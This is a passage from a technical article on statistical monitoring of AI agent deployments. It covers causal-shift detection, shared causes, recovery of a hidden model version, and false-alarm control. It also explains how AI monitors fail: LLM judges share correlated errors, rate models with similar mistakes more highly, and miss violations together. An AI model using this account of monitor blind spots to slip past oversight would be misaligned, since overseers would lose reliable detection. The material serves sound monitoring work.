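2. Compare the groupings of every two variables with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Collect the variables whose groupings match. If the average score within a set is below 0.1, treat the match as chance.
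4. Divide the number of variables in the set by the number in the set and all its recorded ancestors. If this "coverage" is at least 0.6, report selection bias. Otherwise, report a hidden confounder.

In the running example, a change in the share of risky tasks shifts the observed mechanisms of A and T but not those of C, W or D. The set {A, T} has three other recorded ancestors, so its coverage is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and STRUBI reports a hidden confounder. Suppose instead that the logs contain only flagged sessions, that T affects the flag, and that deployments flag sessions differently. The mechanisms of T and all its ancestors then shift together, so the coverage is 1 and STRUBI reports selection bias.

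The answer depends on which variables the operator records. If the log held only A and T, their coverage would be 1 in both cases, and STRUBI would misclassify R as selection bias. The method also assumes that mechanisms change independently and in fewer than half of comparisons. A software release that changed both the approval screen and the agent's instructions would violate the independence assumption and could look like a hidden confounder.

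Nanavati and colleagues simulated graphs of 3 to 13 recorded variables, with twice as many environments as variables and 500 records per environment. STRUBI made no errors when given the true groupings. When it had to estimate them, it still did better than all five comparison methods, and it did about as well with a learned graph as with the true one. It performed worse when the recorded variables' own mechanisms changed more often. The thresholds came from similar simulations, and the best threshold for coverage rose from 0.46 with 100 records per environment to 0.71 with 1,000, so an operator could not assume that 0.6 suits agent logs.

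They also tested STRUBI on measurements of 11 molecules in human immune cells, collected under different treatments. When they removed the protein PKC from the data, STRUBI correctly detected confounding and found three of the four variables that PKC directly affects. When they kept only cells with high PKC levels before removing it, STRUBI correctly detected selection bias and found six of PKC's eight ancestors. In the original data, it also found three pairs of molecules with linked shifts. Nanavati and colleagues attribute these to known biological interactions, but the pairs could also be false positives.

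Both methods need deployments that differ enough from one another. Chen and colleagues, whose test uses a single dataset, note that sufficiently different environments are hard to obtain in practice. Agent logs are also difficult to use because they consist largely of yes-or-no records and may involve both feedback and hidden causes, a combination that Ni lists as a topic for future research.

### Causes that every deployment shares

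Comparing deployments cannot reveal a cause that is the same in all of them at a given time. If a base model update raises the risk from 4% to 6% everywhere on the same day, the deployments still look alike. Each one differs from its own past, but the operator cannot separate the update's effect from that of anything else that changed that day.

Shared causes also reduce the information in an average. Suppose each of n deployments has a monthly violation rate with variance σ², and any two rates have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

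[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = (σ² ÷ n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent rates would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of deployments:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 deployments and a correlation ρ of 0.05, m is 1,000 ÷ 50.95, or about 20. Adding more deployments barely helps, because m can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 20. A correlation this small is easy to overlook. It arises if a shared cause shifts all the rates together with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while local causes shift each one separately with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

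How much information a shared cause removes depends on the question. If the operator wants to count the violations in these 1,000 deployments this month, no information is lost, because the shared cause's effect is part of the count. If the operator wants to predict the rate after future model updates, 1,000 deployments of the current version give only one example of an update. Comparisons between deployments in the same month can even become more precise, because the shared effect cancels out.

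A supplier can therefore learn more by releasing an update to a random half of deployments first. Suppose each half has 50,000 sessions with write permission and no approval, and the update raises their risk from 4.0% to 4.5%. The difference is 3.9 standard errors if the sessions are independent, and less if sessions within a company resemble each other.

Deployments may also influence one another directly, for example if their agents can exchange messages or write to the same files. Their violation rates could then be correlated even without a shared cause.

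### Correlated errors between language models

Using models from different developers does not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
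|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and about 2 points more often on HELM. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its largest possible value. Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to equally capable models from other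 developers.

This matters for monitors that use one language model to judge another. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

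Neither study gives a correlation that fits directly into the formula for effective sample size. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied that formula to small language models that answered questions about common misconceptions. Ten copies of one model had an error correlation of 0.70, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. The correlation between different model families was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones.

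Begin and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one model family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Adding a second monitor may therefore help much less than expected. If each of two monitors misses 20% of violations, independent monitors would both miss 4%. In general, the share that both miss is

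0.2² + ρ · 0.2 · 0.8

which is 10% for a correlation of 0.40 and 15% for 0.70. A majority vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These figures do not measure how strongly violation rates are correlated between deployments. The models in these studies answered identical questions, so a hard question affected all of them, whereas agents at different companies do different work. The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), OpenAI models did not appear correlated when compared only with one another, but their correlation emerged as more varied models were added. An operator would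 have to estimate ρ from the deployments' own violation rates over many months and several model updates.

### Recovering a hidden model version

A hidden cause that affects every recorded variable makes local monitoring difficult, because it puts all of them in one district. But if the cause has only a few possible values, as an unlogged model version does, the log is a mixture of a few distributions, one for each value, and the operator may be able to recover the cause from it.

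Suppose a provider silently sends 30% of sessions to a new version. The log records three yes-or-no features that are independent given the version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Long reply | 20% | 70% |
| Uses a batch command | 30% | 80% |
| Asks for clarification | 10% | 50% |

The operator sees only how often the features occur separately and together. Let p be the unknown share of the new version, q = p(1 − p), and d₁, d₂ and d₃ the differences between the two columns. The covariance of the first two features is q · d₁ · d₂, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. The average product of all three features' deviations from their means is q · (1 − 2p) · d₁ · d₂ · d₃. Squaring this number and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes the unknown differences and leaves

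(1 − 2p)² ÷ q = 1 ÷ q − 4

In the example, the covariances are 0.0525, 0.042 and 0.042, and the three-way average is 0.0084. The ratio is 0.762, so q is 0.21 and p is 30%, or 70% if we swap the names of the versions. We can then calculate the differences between the columns from the covariances, and the columns themselves from those differences and the features' overall frequencies.

The operator can also estimate the difference in risk between the versions. If T is independent of the features given the version, its covariance with the first feature is q · d₁ times this difference. Suppose the risk is 4% with the old version and 6% with the new one. Measuring the difference at four standard errors would take about 36,000 sessions using the first feature alone, compared with 9,700 if the log recorded the version. Using all three features would reduce the number of sessions needed, but getting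 the version from the provider would reduce it further.

The number of versions must be small relative to the number of features. With n yes-or-no features, the log provides 2ⁿ − 1 independent frequencies, while k versions have kn + k − 1 unknowns. Three features provide seven frequencies, exactly enough for two versions, but three versions would require 11. Even with enough frequencies, recovery fails if the versions behave too similarly.

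Features often affect one another, so they may not be independent given the model version. *Causal Inference Despite Limited Global Confounding via Mixture Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues) gives a method for this case. The method holds some variables fixed to make others independent given the hidden cause, solves several of these simpler problems, and combines the results. It needs a sparse graph with enough variables, and the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of values the hidden cause can take. It would therefore suit a model version better than user intent, which has no short list of possible values.

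### False alarms over thousands of deployments

An operator who tests 10,000 unchanged deployments every day at the 1% level should expect 100 false alarms a day. Lowering the level to 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or five in a million, would limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% a day, but the tests would then miss many real changes.

False discovery control instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most

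k · (accepted false share) ÷ (number of tests)

The procedure then raises an alarm for the k deployments with the smallest p-values. With an accepted share of false alarms of 10%, it raises 60 alarms if 60 is the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is low enough, here at most 0.0006. Among 10,000 unchanged deployments, about six would have p-values that low by chance, which is 10% of 60.

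This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation, but it describes an average over many days. Shared causes make false alarms cluster on the same days. With 10,000 independent one-sided tests a day at the 1% level, there would be about 80 to 120 false alarms on 95% of days. If the test statistics have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, the range widens to about 22 to 270.

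Repeating a test over time creates a separate problem because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. An unchanged deployment tested on fresh data every day at the 1% level has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Sequential testing avoids this by accumulating evidence in a way that allows repeated checks.

Suppose a monitor tests for a rise in risk from 4% to 6%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 after each session with a violation, and multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.98 after each session without one. If the risk is still 4%, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however often the operator checks. Across 10,000 unchanged deployments, an alarm set at 1,000 would produce at most ten expected false alarms in total, instead of 100 a day. If the risk is 6% from the start, the score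 typically reaches 1,000 after about 1,500 sessions.

The score tends to fall while nothing is wrong, so a later change takes longer to detect. The monitor can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1, a method called CUSUM. False alarms then recur, but the average number of sessions between them is at least as large as the threshold. With a threshold of one million and 100 relevant sessions a day in each of 10,000 deployments, the operator would get at most about one false alarm a day on average. Detecting a rise to 6% in one deployment would take about 3,000 sessions, or a month.

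If the scores are not reset, the operator can combine them with false discovery control. If the operator accepts a 10% share of false alarms, the rule raises k alarms when the k highest scores are all at least 10,000 ÷ (0.1 · k), which is about 1,670 for 60 alarms. Unlike the guarantee of the procedure based on p-values, this rule's guarantee holds under any correlation between deployments.

A shared update that makes every agent riskier would still produce thousands of correct alarms with the same cause. The operator should therefore first test the average across all deployments, then test how far each deployment departs from that average.
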